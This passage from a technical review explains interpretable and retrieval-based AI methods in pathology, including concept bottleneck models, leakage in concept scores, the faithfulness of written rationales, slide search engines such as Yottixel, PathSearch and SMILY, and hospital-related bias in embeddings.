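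For each of the four misclassified slides, at least two pathologists were unsure about the model's answer and wanted further examination. They based this judgment on the patches and the diagnosis, so the result supports showing patches more than it supports showing concept scores.

### ConcepPath

GPT-4o can suggest concepts from memory, but some of them may be wrong. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly about subtypes of stomach cancer, it linked signet-ring cells to tumours that carry the Epstein–Barr virus, although these cells are more typical of another subtype. *Aligning Knowledge Concepts to Whole Slide Images for Precise Histopathology Image Analysis* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) corrected this by giving GPT-4 published papers to work from.

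For the ConcepPath model, GPT-4 read one paper at a time, summarised the features linked to each diagnosis, ranked them and rewrote them as visual descriptions. People then removed duplicates and features not visible on a slide. Because each concept comes from a known paper, a pathologist can check its source. Concepts drawn from papers gave better results than those GPT-4 produced without the papers, especially for stomach cancer.

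ConcepPath also adds learned concepts, which have no description. Each is a list of numbers that training adjusts to improve the diagnosis. With them, AUROC rose by 1.04 percentage points for lung cancer subtypes, 1.16 for the protein HER2 in breast cancer and 3.96 for EBV in stomach cancer. The last figure is uncertain because only 26 of the 268 stomach cancers carried the virus. Performance was best with four learned concepts per class for lung cancer and eight for EBV, and declined with twelve.

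These gains come with a loss of interpretability. The software can highlight the patches closest to a learned concept, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists still have to work out what it means. Removing the learned concepts lowered performance more, on average, than removing the expert ones, so the model relies heavily on concepts that have no names.

The named concepts are not entirely transparent either, since each combines its description with a learned vector that can shift its meaning. ConcepPath uses the concepts to weight the patches, then passes on weighted averages of the full patch embeddings, so it also lacks a true bottleneck. Those embeddings can carry information about staining, inflammation or anything else in the tissue, and a pathologist has no single "keratinization" score to correct.

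*CLEAR-HPV* (2026) describes a rule for head and neck cancers that finds concepts automatically and measures what share of the slide each one covers. It then adds up the shares of the concepts that were more common in training slides with human papillomavirus. The rule is easy to follow, but people have to interpret the concepts. *SAGE* (2026) instead uses text concepts to explain existing survival models. Users can try a new vocabulary without retraining the model, but the model doesn't use the concepts to make its predictions.

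### Information that leaks through the scores

Concept bottleneck models base every prediction on scores for named concepts, so developers often describe them as interpretable by design. But a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem known as leakage.

Suppose a jointly trained model gives cribriform glands a score of 0.9 if the slide comes from a specialist centre and 0.7 if it comes from a general hospital. A pathologist would read both scores as "present", but with the weights from the earlier example, the probability of pattern 4 would be 0.70 for the first slide and 0.61 for the second. If the specialist centre treats more aggressive cancers, this difference in scores could make the model more accurate, but the explanation would still mention only cribriform glands.

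*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. A concept leaks information about the diagnosis Y if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated leakage on the same collection of knee X-rays. They compared jointly trained models, each limited to a single concept, with models given that concept's true value. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while the models given the true values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Since the detectors' scores predicted arthritis better than the true values did, the scores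 must have contained information beyond the concepts.

Independent training largely removed this advantage, with errors between 0.58 and 0.79. When the models had all ten concepts, independent training gave only a slightly higher error than joint training, at 0.44 compared with 0.42. That increase seems acceptable for a model that pathologists are supposed to correct.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another remedy, a "hard" bottleneck, which rounds each score to yes or no before computing the diagnosis. The scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would both become 1, so the final function could not infer the hospital from them. But rounding also discards uncertainty. In the earlier example, if the other two concepts are absent, raising the cribriform score from 0.49 to 0.51 would raise the probability from 0.27 to 0.73. A hard bottleneck would therefore be a poor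 fit for soft labels.

Developers can also measure leakage. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) rank the concepts from least to most related to the answer. They then train simple classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on, once with the true values and once with the model's scores. If the classifiers trained on the model's scores do better, the scores are leaking.

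A model can have a low leakage score because it bypasses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM had almost no leakage (0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck model) because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Developers therefore also need to check that the concept scores affect the model's answer. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes such a check on ultrasound images. Setting every concept score above 0.1 to zero lowered AUROC from 0.867 to 0.702. This shows that the model depended on its scores, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because removing leaked information from the scores could also lower AUROC.

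### Scores that do not match their names

Even without leakage, the concept detector remains an opaque network. Its scores can show that the model chose pattern 4 because of cribriform glands, but not why the glands scored 0.9. Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to see which parts of a photograph affected each concept in the bird models. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the legs. They caution that the heatmap methods may partly explain these results. The training labels may also have contributed, because they gave every bird of a species the same concepts, so a detector could predict the concepts accurately by recognising the species.

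Deriving scores from text adds the risk that the vision-language model will match a phrase to different image features than a pathologist would, as when CONCH confused fat with "fibrous tissue". In tests outside pathology, Debole and colleagues found that concept labels from such models could differ considerably from expert annotations, even when experts had written the descriptions. Models with poor concepts often still gave the right answer, so high diagnostic accuracy does not guarantee a sound explanation.

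Lazard and colleagues quantified, on whole slides, their finding that explanations work better when limited to a few selected concepts. Their method, SCOPE, expresses a slide's embedding as a combination of a few concepts from a list of 989, plus a remainder that the concepts do not capture. A language model then summarises the concepts that support each diagnosis, and the team scores the summary from 0 to 1 against the pathologists' description.

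| Source of the explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Concepts picked at random | 0.09 |
| Similarity to every concept | 0.11 |
| Only the 25 most similar concepts in each patch | 0.31 |
| A sparse combination of concepts for each patch | 0.47 |
| SCOPE, a sparse combination for the whole slide | 0.50 |

Sparse combinations work better because they leave out redundant concepts. If "clear cytoplasm" already accounts for part of an embedding, a near-synonym adds little and drops out. However, this method was less accurate than plain similarity at scoring individual concepts on representative patches.

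The choice of vision-language model mattered just as much. SCOPE scored 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP-L, 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH, although all three supported accurate diagnoses. Concept MIL relies on CONCH and uses plain similarity scores, though its short, checked lists of concepts should reduce the risk of spurious matches. Developers should test a vision-language model's concepts as well as its diagnoses before choosing it.

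### When the list is incomplete

A strict bottleneck discards any information outside its list of concepts, which can greatly reduce accuracy. In *ConceptM3oE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) classified childhood brain tumours into four groups, using 199 slides and concepts that a language model had extracted from pathology reports. When each concept was a single score, macro-F1 was 0.415 in one version of the model and 0.368 in another. When each concept was a longer list of numbers and the model could also use other image information, macro-F1 rose to 0.749 and 0.747, respectively.

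An incomplete list of concepts may not be the only reason for the gap. The single scores carried almost no information about the diagnosis at any point in training, which suggests that the model had not learned the concepts properly. A strict bottleneck with ten well-chosen concepts had not worsened performance on the knee X-rays.

The extra route also weakens the explanation. Suppose it adds 1.2 to the total in the earlier example. The probability of pattern 4 would start at 0.89, and correcting the cribriform score to 0.1 would lower it only to 0.61. The model would still predict pattern 4, perhaps because the extra route carries image information that still reflects the supposed cribriform glands.

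Wang and colleagues also compared the six most influential concepts for one tumour that the model classified correctly with a neuropathologist's reasoning. Five matched, but the model's explanation was wrong about the sixth, cell division. The model rated it as low (0.019), although the pathology report had recorded six dividing cells in ten high-power fields.

A broader concept list can recover much of the accuracy without an extra route. Lazard and colleagues built a strict version of SCOPE that drops the remainder and diagnoses from the 989-concept list alone. Its average AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for an unrestricted model, although some tasks needed a new cut-off for calling a slide positive. An attention network still weights each patch.

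A list of 3,346 concepts worked no better than one of 989, but adding the specific terms that were missing for each diagnosis raised the average explanation score by 5 percentage points, and by 22 for one type of liver cancer. A development team still needs pathologists to identify the missing terms.

### Explanations that the model writes itself

Some pathology models give a written reason for the grade instead of concept scores, such as "pattern 4, because the glands are cribriform". This looks like a pathologist's report, but the design doesn't force the grade to depend on the reason given.

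Researchers often evaluate these rationales by comparing them with an expert's. *PathReasoner-R1* (2026) uses scoring instructions that give up to five points for matching a pathologist's observations and logic. A high score shows that the text is plausible, but doesn't show whether it is faithful to how the model reached its decision.

Researchers could test whether a rationale is faithful by changing it and checking whether the answer changes too. If they replace "cribriform" with "well-formed" and the model still answers "pattern 4", the stated reason probably did not affect the answer. If the answer changes, the model may have used the reason, or it may defer to whatever text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) argues that this deference is a dominant problem in medical models that combine images and text, and that earlier tests did not control for it. It also cites research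 showing that the written reasoning of text-only models need not represent how they reached their answers.

The other evidence also comes from outside pathology. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that general vision-language models can give a correct answer after describing things that are not in the image, or a wrong answer after describing it accurately. *Med-StepBench* (2026) tested whether models could detect false statements about medical images. Adding a plausible written rationale made them rely less on the image, and rationales written by clinicians generally did more harm than those written by language models. Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of those tested, but fluent medical prose could still mislead a model asked to check another model's explanation.

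Text that a language model writes from concept contributions, as in SCOPE, is easier to check because a pathologist can compare it with the numbers, but it can still be wrong. SCOPE's summary for head and neck cancers linked to papillomavirus correctly mentioned dense lymphocytes and dark-blue tumour cells with little cytoplasm, but it also described the pattern as typical of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. A pathologist who reviewed SCOPE's explanations found that the most common error was a concept that did not belong in the organ under study.

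## Finding similar past cases

Similar-case retrieval searches an archive for diagnosed images or slides that look like a new one. A hospital can use the results to explain a diagnostic model's prediction or to give the pathologist reference material. The two uses are easy to confuse because they can look identical on screen.

### Explanation or reference material

Retrieved cases explain a model's prediction only if the model uses them to make that prediction or if they are retrieved using the model's own representation of the images. Other cases may still help the pathologist.

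A nearest-neighbour classifier offers the most direct explanation. It finds the archived images whose embeddings lie closest to the new one and returns their most common diagnosis. If the three nearest patches are two of Gleason pattern 4 and one of pattern 3, the classifier returns pattern 4 because of those three patches. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) uses this to identify the images behind each wrong answer.

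Most diagnostic models make predictions without consulting an archive, but developers can still take the embedding a model computes just before its final layer and look up the past cases with the closest embeddings. *Towards Scalable Diagnostic-Driven Whole-Slide Image Retrieval for Pathology Archives* (Liu, Wally and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR-WSI, a system that uses one embedding per slide for both diagnosis and search.

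These neighbours show which cases the model represents in a similar way, but they are weaker evidence because the final layer may not use everything that makes two embeddings close. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the final layer uses only the first, and the new slide's embedding is (0.9, 5). A past case at (0.1, 5) is 0.8 away, while one at (0.9, 3) is 2 away. The search ranks the first case higher, even though the model gives the second case the same output as the new slide.

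An independent search engine, such as Google's SMILY, has its own encoder. A hospital could run one alongside a grading model and find five similar biopsies, all graded 3 + 4. The pathologist could learn from them, but the grading model doesn't use them to produce its grade.

### How a prototype network computes its answer

A prototype network makes its prediction by comparing a new image with past images. Researchers at Duke University introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in 2018 and tested it on photographs of birds and cars. During training, the network learns a small set of prototypes for each class. Each prototype is the embedding of a small region in a real training image, so the software can display that region.

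To classify a new image, the network measures the distance d between each prototype and every region of the image. It keeps the closest region for each prototype and converts the distance into a similarity score:

s = ln[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each class.

In this invented example, a network with three prototypes examines a prostate patch:

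| Prototype | Gleason pattern | Smallest d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, well-formed glands | 3 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Fused glands | 4 | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Cribriform glands | 4 | 4.0 | 0.22 |

If each prototype counts only towards its own pattern, with a weight of 1, pattern 4 scores 2.62 and pattern 3 scores 0.69. These scores convert to a probability of 0.87 for pattern 4. The pathologist would see the best-matching region beside the fused glands from the training case. ProtoMIL, a later design, extends the method to whole slides by comparing patches with prototypes and using attention to combine the similarities.

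The model does use the comparison in its computation, but an opaque network still produces the embeddings being compared. Two regions could have similar embeddings because both contain fused glands or because both have a dark stain. Developers could test whether the stain matters by changing it in the new image and checking whether the similarity falls.

### From an archive to a ranked list

Search engines follow much the same steps whether their results serve as explanations or as reference material. Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology Foundation Models for Training-Free Case Retrieval in Salivary Gland Tumors*, built one for a group of rare tumours that are hard to tell apart:

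1. **Archive:** The team scanned 974 slides from 137 diagnosed cases.
2. **Patches:** Software removed damaged or blurred areas and cut the remaining tissue into about 3.2 million patches, each 256 micrometres wide.
3. **Embeddings:** A foundation model converted each patch into a list of up to 2,048 numbers, which the software compressed and stored.
4. **Query:** A pathologist marks a region of a new slide, and the software embeds its patches in the same way. It averages patches that look alike and searches separately for those that differ.
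5. **Distance:** The software compares the query with the archived patches by cosine similarity.
6. **Ranking:** It groups the matching patches by case and gives each case a score.
7. **Display:** The pathologist sees a list of cases with their diagnoses and can inspect the matching patches on the original slides.

The ranking score adds two parts: how well the case's best patches match the query, and how well all its retrieved patches match. The software multiplies the second part by 1 − e^(−n/5), where n is the number of retrieved patches, so a single coincidental match counts for much less than consistent similarity. If both parts are 0.9 before this multiplication, a case with one retrieved patch scores 1.06 and a case with 15 scores 1.76.

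### Searching by patch, mosaic or slide

Roesel and colleagues indexed every usable patch. This suits a pathologist who wants to find a small feature, because the software discards no tissue in advance. However, the index is large. At four bytes per number, 3.2 million embeddings of 2,048 numbers would take about 26 gigabytes. Compression reduces this to about 0.4 gigabytes, but the search may then miss the closest match.

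*Yottixel* (Kalra, Choi and colleagues, 2019) stores only a selection of each slide's patches, called a mosaic. It sorts the patches into nine groups by colour and selects about 5% from each group, spread across the tissue. A neural network then embeds the selected patches.

To save space, Yottixel reduces each embedding to a barcode that records only whether each number is higher or lower than the one before it. The embedding (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9) becomes "up, down, up", or 101. The distance between two barcodes, called the Hamming distance, is the number of positions at which they differ.

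Yottixel compares a new slide with an archived one by measuring the distance from each patch of the new slide to its closest match in the archived slide, then taking the median. If three patches have closest matches at distances of 40, 55 and 300, the distance between the slides is 55. Using the median keeps one odd patch, such as a tissue fold, from distorting the result. But if the odd patch is the only one with tumour, the median leaves out the most important tissue on the slide.

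The selection can also leave out a small tumour entirely. If ten patches contain tumour and the software picks 5% of all patches at random, it will miss all ten about 60% of the time. Sorting by colour first reduces this risk only if the tumour differs in colour from the surrounding tissue.

The third option is to store one embedding per slide, as CLEAR-WSI does. Comparisons are then quick, and every slide takes up the same storage space, but averaging the patch embeddings can hide differences within the tissue. If half the patches have the embedding (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which is also the average for a slide where every patch has the embedding (0.5, 0.5).

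| Search by | Stored for each slide | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | All usable patches | Can find a small feature | Large index |
| Mosaic | Selected patches | Keeps some local detail | May leave out a small tumour |
| Slide | One embedding | Fast, with predictable storage | Blends different tissues together |

### PathSearch's 16 tokens

*Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PathSearch, which combines a mosaic with a slide embedding. It summarises each slide in 16 tokens instead of selecting patches. Each token is an average of all the slide's patch embeddings, weighted by its own attention weights. Training penalises tokens that resemble one another, so different tokens should capture different tissue.

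PathSearch converts the tokens into barcodes and compares them by the median of the closest distances, as Yottixel does. Comparing two slides takes 16 × 16 = 256 token comparisons, regardless of slide size. A mosaic method that keeps 500 patches from each slide needs 500 × 500 = 250,000 comparisons, nearly a thousand times as many.

PathSearch also merges the 16 tokens into one embedding for the slide. The team trained the system on 6,926 pairs of slides and pathology reports so that each slide's embedding lies close to that of its report. This lets users search with text as well as images. When the query is a slide, the final ranking combines both distances:

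D = D(tokens) + β × D(slide)

The software first puts the two distances on a common scale, and β sets how much the second one counts.

The saving comes only at search time. PathSearch must embed every patch before it can build the tokens, whereas Yottixel embeds only the patches it selects. In the team's tests, Yottixel took about 48 seconds to index a slide, and methods that embed every patch took about 2.5 times as long.

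### Scoring one query by hand

Researchers usually test a search engine by removing one slide from the archive, using it as the query and checking whether the slides that come back have the same diagnosis. They repeat this for every slide. Ideally, they also remove any other slides from the same patient, which would be unfairly easy to match.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the closest slide has the correct diagnosis. Majority vote at k is the share for which the most common diagnosis among the k closest slides is correct. Wang and colleagues break ties by using the diagnosis of the highest-ranked slide.

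Suppose the correct grade for a query is 3 + 4 and the search returns these five biopsies:

| Rank | Grade |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 |
| 2 | 3 + 4 |
| 3 | 3 + 4 |
| 4 | 3 + 3 |
| 5 | 4 + 3 |

The top-1 result is wrong. The majority vote at 3 is correct because two of the first three biopsies are 3 + 4. At 5, the grades 3 + 3 and 3 + 4 tie with two votes each. The tie goes to 3 + 3 because it ranks first, so the vote is wrong.

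Other studies use different measures. Roesel and colleagues count a search as successful if at least one of the k retrieved cases has the correct diagnosis, so this search would succeed at k = 5. Liu and colleagues report precision at k, the share of the k retrieved slides with the correct diagnosis, which is 2/5, or 40%, for this search.

Counting a search as successful if any retrieved case has the correct diagnosis is much more lenient than using a majority vote. If a diagnosis makes up a fifth of a large archive, at least one of five cases picked at random will have it 67% of the time. So results from studies that use different measures are not directly comparable.

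### How well the search engines perform

In Yottixel's first tests, a majority vote among five slides distinguished two types of lung cancer with about 70% accuracy and two groups of adrenal tumours with more than 90%. Lahr, Alfasly and colleagues later tested Yottixel and three other engines on seven datasets covering almost 2,500 patients (*Analysis and Validation of Image Search Engines in Histopathology*, 2024).

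Prostate grading was among the hardest tasks. On 1,000 biopsies with six possible labels (benign or one of five grade groups), Yottixel reached a macro-F1 of 0.32 when the label was chosen by majority vote among the five most similar cases. SISH, a later engine built on Yottixel, reached 0.36 but could not process 569 of the biopsies. On the team's own slides, the best macro-F1 scores were 0.77 for liver disease and 0.56 for 16 breast tumour subtypes plus normal tissue. The study concludes that accuracy is "still below acceptable for clinical utility".

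SISH also needed about 31 megabytes of storage per slide on the team's own data, compared with 0.12 for Yottixel. The study comes from the laboratory that developed Yottixel, so its ranking of the engines needs independent confirmation, though the laboratory had little reason to understate Yottixel's accuracy. *On Image Search in Histopathology* (2024) adds that SISH and another engine, RetCCL, were trained and tested on data from the same public collection, and that strict separation of the training and test data could not be verified.

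Wang and colleagues tested PathSearch on eight tasks. The last column gives the best result among the other methods:

| Task | Slides | Top-1 accuracy | Majority vote at 5 | Best other method, vote at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, kidney and breast cancer types | 502 | 91.4% | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Prostate: benign or malignant | 578 | 83.9% | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| Lung, frozen sections: benign or malignant | 562 | 82.3% | 85.8% | 83.2% |
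| Lymph nodes: breast cancer or none | 898 | 81.3% | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Ovarian cancer subtypes | 513 | 75.8% | 82.7% | 81.0% |
| Breast: atypical or malignant | 282 | 75.9% | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| Rare cancers in a mixed archive | 1,198 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Liver cancer: low or high risk | 231 | 88.7% | 81.0% | 80.1% |

PathSearch scored highest on every task when the five most similar cases it retrieved were used for a majority vote, though mostly by small margins. Its lead of 0.9 percentage points on liver cancer amounts to about two slides. On ovarian cancer, another model had better top-1 accuracy, at 79.4%.

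Much of the improvement since the older tests probably comes from the patch encoder. With the same modern encoder as PathSearch, Yottixel came within about two and a half points of it on the first task. Adding the token comparison to PathSearch's slide embedding raised top-1 accuracy by an average of only 1.6% in relative terms. The prostate task did not involve grading, so it does not show whether newer engines can separate pattern 3 from pattern 4.

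### Salivary gland tumours

The study by Roesel and colleagues, from October 2026, tested retrieval where a trained classifier would have few examples to learn from. Its 137 cases covered 12 diagnoses, three of which had only two cases each. The team removed one case at a time and used a region of it, chosen by a pathologist, to search the rest. These figures give every diagnosis equal weight:

| Foundation model | Correct case ranked first | Correct case in top 3 | Correct case in top 5 |
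|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas2 | 62.5% | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| Atlas2-B | 52.3% | 71.5% | 77.6% |
| Atlas2-S | 54.4% | 65.2% | 73.7% |
| UNI2-h | 50.2% | 66.6% | 72.9% |

Atlas2 did best, but the differences were not statistically significant. A single query about a diagnosis with two cases can change the average by more than four points. One of the researchers co-founded Aignostics, which provided the Atlas2 models.

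The models sometimes found a match even when a diagnosis had few cases. Melanoma and carcinoid tumour had two cases each, so each query had only one correct match, and every model ranked it first. Basal cell adenocarcinoma also had two cases, but no model ranked the correct match first. Results were also poor for the broad label "adenocarcinoma", perhaps because it covers tumours that look different.

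When software rather than a pathologist chose the query region, the first result was correct only about half the time. All the slides came from one hospital and one type of scanner, so the study does not show how well the search would work on slides from other hospitals or scanner types.

### Searching with the model's own diagnosis

CLEAR-WSI, from November 2026, ranks archived slides by their similarity to a new slide, then keeps only those for which it predicted the same diagnosis as for the new slide. After each search, it adds the new slide and its predicted diagnosis to the archive.

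Liu and colleagues tested this on small archives, which grew during the experiment:

| Task | Archive size, start to end | Precision at 5 | Best other engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes: normal or tumour | 27 to 156 | 89.9% | 86.8% |
| Breast: three groups | 64 to 151 | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| Breast: seven subtypes | 64 to 151 | 46.8% | 44.8% |
| Breast cancer: HER2 status | 18 to 34 | 76.3% | 72.5% |

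The HER2 test had only 16 queries, so the lead of 3.75 points equals three of the 80 retrieved slides. The other engines also used older encoders. On the lymph nodes, changing CLEAR-WSI's encoder from Prov-GigaPath to UNI raised its average precision from 70.0% to 89.7%, a gain far larger than its lead over the other engines.

The study also reports precision of up to 99.2% when the filter uses the query's true diagnosis. This is an upper limit for the method, since a pathologist using the search to find a diagnosis would not already know it.

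The filter raised average precision on the seven breast subtypes from 41.4% to 44.0%, but it makes the results less useful for checking the model. If the model mistakes a benign slide for cancer, the filter will return only slides that the model also classifies as cancer, and the pathologist may take these matches as independent support for the diagnosis. A hospital should also show unfiltered results, and label them with the pathologists' diagnoses instead of the model's.

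### Neighbours from the same hospital

Similar embeddings can reflect how a hospital prepared its slides instead of what disease they show. de Jong and colleagues measured this in ten foundation models, using 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they looked at its 50 nearest neighbours and computed:

Robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

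A value below 1 means neighbours shared a centre more often than a cancer type. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When Phikon-v2 was wrong about the cancer type, the closest neighbours with the wrong type came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) introduced a measure that scores each image individually. It compares the image's average distance to two groups of five neighbours: the nearest with the same disease from other hospitals, and the nearest with a different disease from the same hospital.

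Margin = (b − a) / (b + a)

Suppose a tumour patch has an average distance of 0.30 to tumour patches from other hospitals and 0.20 to normal patches from its own hospital. The margin is (0.20 − 0.30) / 0.50 = −0.2. It is negative because the hospital influences these distances more than the disease does.

The researchers tested 20 patch encoders on lymph nodes. From a patch's nearest neighbours, they could identify its hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy. The encoders in the retrieval studies differed considerably:

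| Encoder | Retrieval study | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH v1.5 | PathSearch | 0.19 | 17.4% |
| UNI2-h | Salivary gland tumours | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | CLEAR-WSI | −0.03 | 65.1% |

Even Virchow2, which tied for the highest median, had a margin of zero or less for 12.9% of patches. These figures are for the encoders alone, and the layers that a search engine adds could strengthen or weaken the hospital's influence.

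The problem also affects whole prostate biopsies. With 1,000 biopsies from two centres, only one of four slide-level models had a positive median margin. With 3,000 biopsies and six grade groups, all four medians were negative, meaning that a typical biopsy was closer to biopsies of a different grade from its own centre than to biopsies of the same grade from the other centre. The two sets of biopsies also differed in other ways, so the finer grades may not be the only reason for the drop.

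A hospital can compute this margin for its own archive if it has a diagnosis and a source for each slide. It can also show the source next to every search result and repeat the search using only cases from other sources. If the most common diagnosis among the results changes, the first results may have depended on the hospital the slides came from. These checks can't detect bias from a cause that nobody recorded, such as a change of stain supplier.

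Correcting the colours does not fully solve the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 foundation models in which performance still dropped between centres after researchers adjusted both stains and embeddings. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrains the encoders instead, and evaluates ten of them on a benchmark with 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centres.

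### Diagnoses missing from the archive

A search engine always returns the nearest cases, even if none of them has the right diagnosis. PathSearch scored high on rare cancers, but the archive contained the correct diagnoses, so the score does not measure how it performs when they are missing.

A low similarity score could serve as a warning, but the scores are not very reliable. In the salivary gland study, even with the best model, a correct match scored higher than an incorrect one only 75% of the time. To choose a warning threshold, a team could remove every case of one diagnosis from the archive, search with one of the removed cases and see how far the scores fall. The display should also show how many cases of each diagnosis the archive holds.

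Majority votes are unsuitable for very rare diagnoses. If the archive has only one matching case, that case can win a vote among the five retrieved cases only if it ranks first and no two of the other four share a diagnosis. A list of individual cases gives the pathologist a chance to notice the match.

### Wrong or outdated labels

An archived diagnosis may have been wrong from the start, or the classification may have changed since. Roesel and colleagues cite a Dutch series in which expert review disagreed with 8.3% of salivary gland tumour diagnoses. If 8.3% of an archive's labels were wrong and the errors were independent, 35% of searches would return at least one mislabelled case among the top five.

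A team can look for labelling errors by using each archived case as a query. If most of a case's neighbours have a different diagnosis, a pathologist should review the case. Some of these cases will be unusual examples with correct labels, so the software should not change labels automatically. This check can also miss a systematic error, because a mislabelled case's neighbours may have the same wrong label.

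### Similar images with different diagnoses

Some diseases look alike even to experts. In the liver data that Lahr and colleagues used, doctors had distinguished alcoholic from non-alcoholic disease partly by the patient's history and laboratory tests. An image search cannot recover that information, so the display should include the clinical facts and further tests that settled each past diagnosis.

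Conversely, a case with the correct diagnosis may not help. For the biopsy with crowded glands, a search might return five biopsies graded 3 + 4, all with obvious cribriform growth. They would all count as correct on every accuracy measure, but none would help the pathologist decide whether the glands in the new biopsy are fused or cut at an angle.

Researchers can detect this by asking pathologists to rate how relevant each result is, as four did in PathSearch's reader study. The ratings are most informative when the pathologists have a specific question in mind and cannot see the archived diagnoses. For the crowded glands, the most useful result might be a 3 + 3 biopsy in which the next slice showed that similar glands were separate. A search by overall similarity could rank that biopsy low unless the pathologist can specify which feature matters.

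## Letting pathologists steer the image search by concept

Google Research's *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology* reports that researchers watched pathologists use the tool and found that users needed to guide the search from case to case. For the biopsy with crowded glands, an unguided search might match the amount of stroma when the pathologist cares only about gland fusion.

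In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) describe tools that let pathologists control the search, and how 12 pathologists used them. One tool turns a concept vector into a slider, so a pathologist can search for similar cases with more or less gland fusion.

### What the pathologists asked for

The team worked with three pathologists for several months, meeting them for an hour about every other week. The first sessions used interviews, thinking aloud and paper cut-outs of search results, and later ones used working prototypes.

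When the pathologists were choosing between diagnoses, they wanted to see the most similar images from each diagnosis, not just the most likely one. One described this as a "safety net" for the question "what else could this look like?" An ordinary ranked list may leave some diagnoses out. If the 15 nearest images are all pattern 4, the pathologist never sees a similar pattern 3 image. The team therefore let users choose which diagnoses to compare and group the results by diagnosis.

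Above all, the pathologists wanted to control which kind of similarity counted. They could point to some features, such as a particular gland. Others ran through the whole image, and the pathologists described these with words such as "sheets", "rosette" and "silky". Their interests also changed during a case. A pathologist might care about inflammation at first and later want the search to ignore it, so no fixed measure of similarity could have met all their needs.

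### Three ways to refine a search

SMILY represents each image as an embedding of 128 numbers and displays about 15 of the nearest archived images per page. The team added three refinement tools that change the query but not the neural network.

To refine by region, the pathologist crops part of the image, and the crop becomes the new query. SMILY compares it with archived crops of a similar size. The network cannot process very long or narrow crops, so the software outlines in red the area it will use.

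To refine by example, the pathologist selects search results that show the desired feature. SMILY averages their embeddings and uses the average as the new query in place of the original image. If two chosen images have embeddings (0.4, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6), the new query is (0.5, 0.7). Anything else the examples have in common, such as a lot of stroma, also affects the results.

The pathologist moves a slider to refine the search by concept. This works even when the concept appears in neither the query image nor the first results, so the pathologist can search for similar tissue with more fused glands.

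### How the team made the sliders

Pathologists first listed the concepts that matter in diagnosing prostate cancer, including tissue components, growth patterns and flaws in slide preparation. Two pathologists then recorded which concepts appeared in each of 100 images. The team used these labels to train a concept activation vector, v, for each concept, with random images that lacked the concept as counterexamples.

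Moving the slider by an amount s changes the query embedding q to:

q′ = q + s × v

Suppose the query is (0.2, 0.5), the vector for fused glands is (0.6, 0.8) and the pathologist moves the slider to +0.5. The new query is (0.2 + 0.3, 0.5 + 0.4) = (0.5, 0.9). With three invented images in the archive, the order of the results reverses:

| Archived image | Embedding | Distance before | Distance after |
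|---|---|---|---|
| Separate glands, 3 + 3 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| A few joined glands, 3 + 4 | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Many fused glands, 4 + 4 | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The sliders needed few labels. Vectors trained on 20 images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees) with vectors trained on all the examples of the same concept. This shows that the direction is fairly stable, but not that it is correct.

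### Did the results contain more of the concept?

Before testing SMILY as a whole, the team checked whether each tool worked as intended. Two pathologists rated how strongly the desired feature appeared in the search results, from 1 to 7, without knowing which results came from a refined search.

| Tool | Query images | Rating with refinement | Rating without | Comparisons in which refinement increased the feature |
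|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 10 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 88% |
| Example | 40 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 82% |
| Concept | 40 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 99% |

The region test used images in which the important gland filled only about a quarter of the picture. The other two tests shared 40 images and four concepts: the amount of stroma, overstaining with eosin, fused glands and tubular glands. Refining by example reduced the desired feature in 7% of comparisons, either because the first results contained no good examples or because the chosen examples mixed several features.

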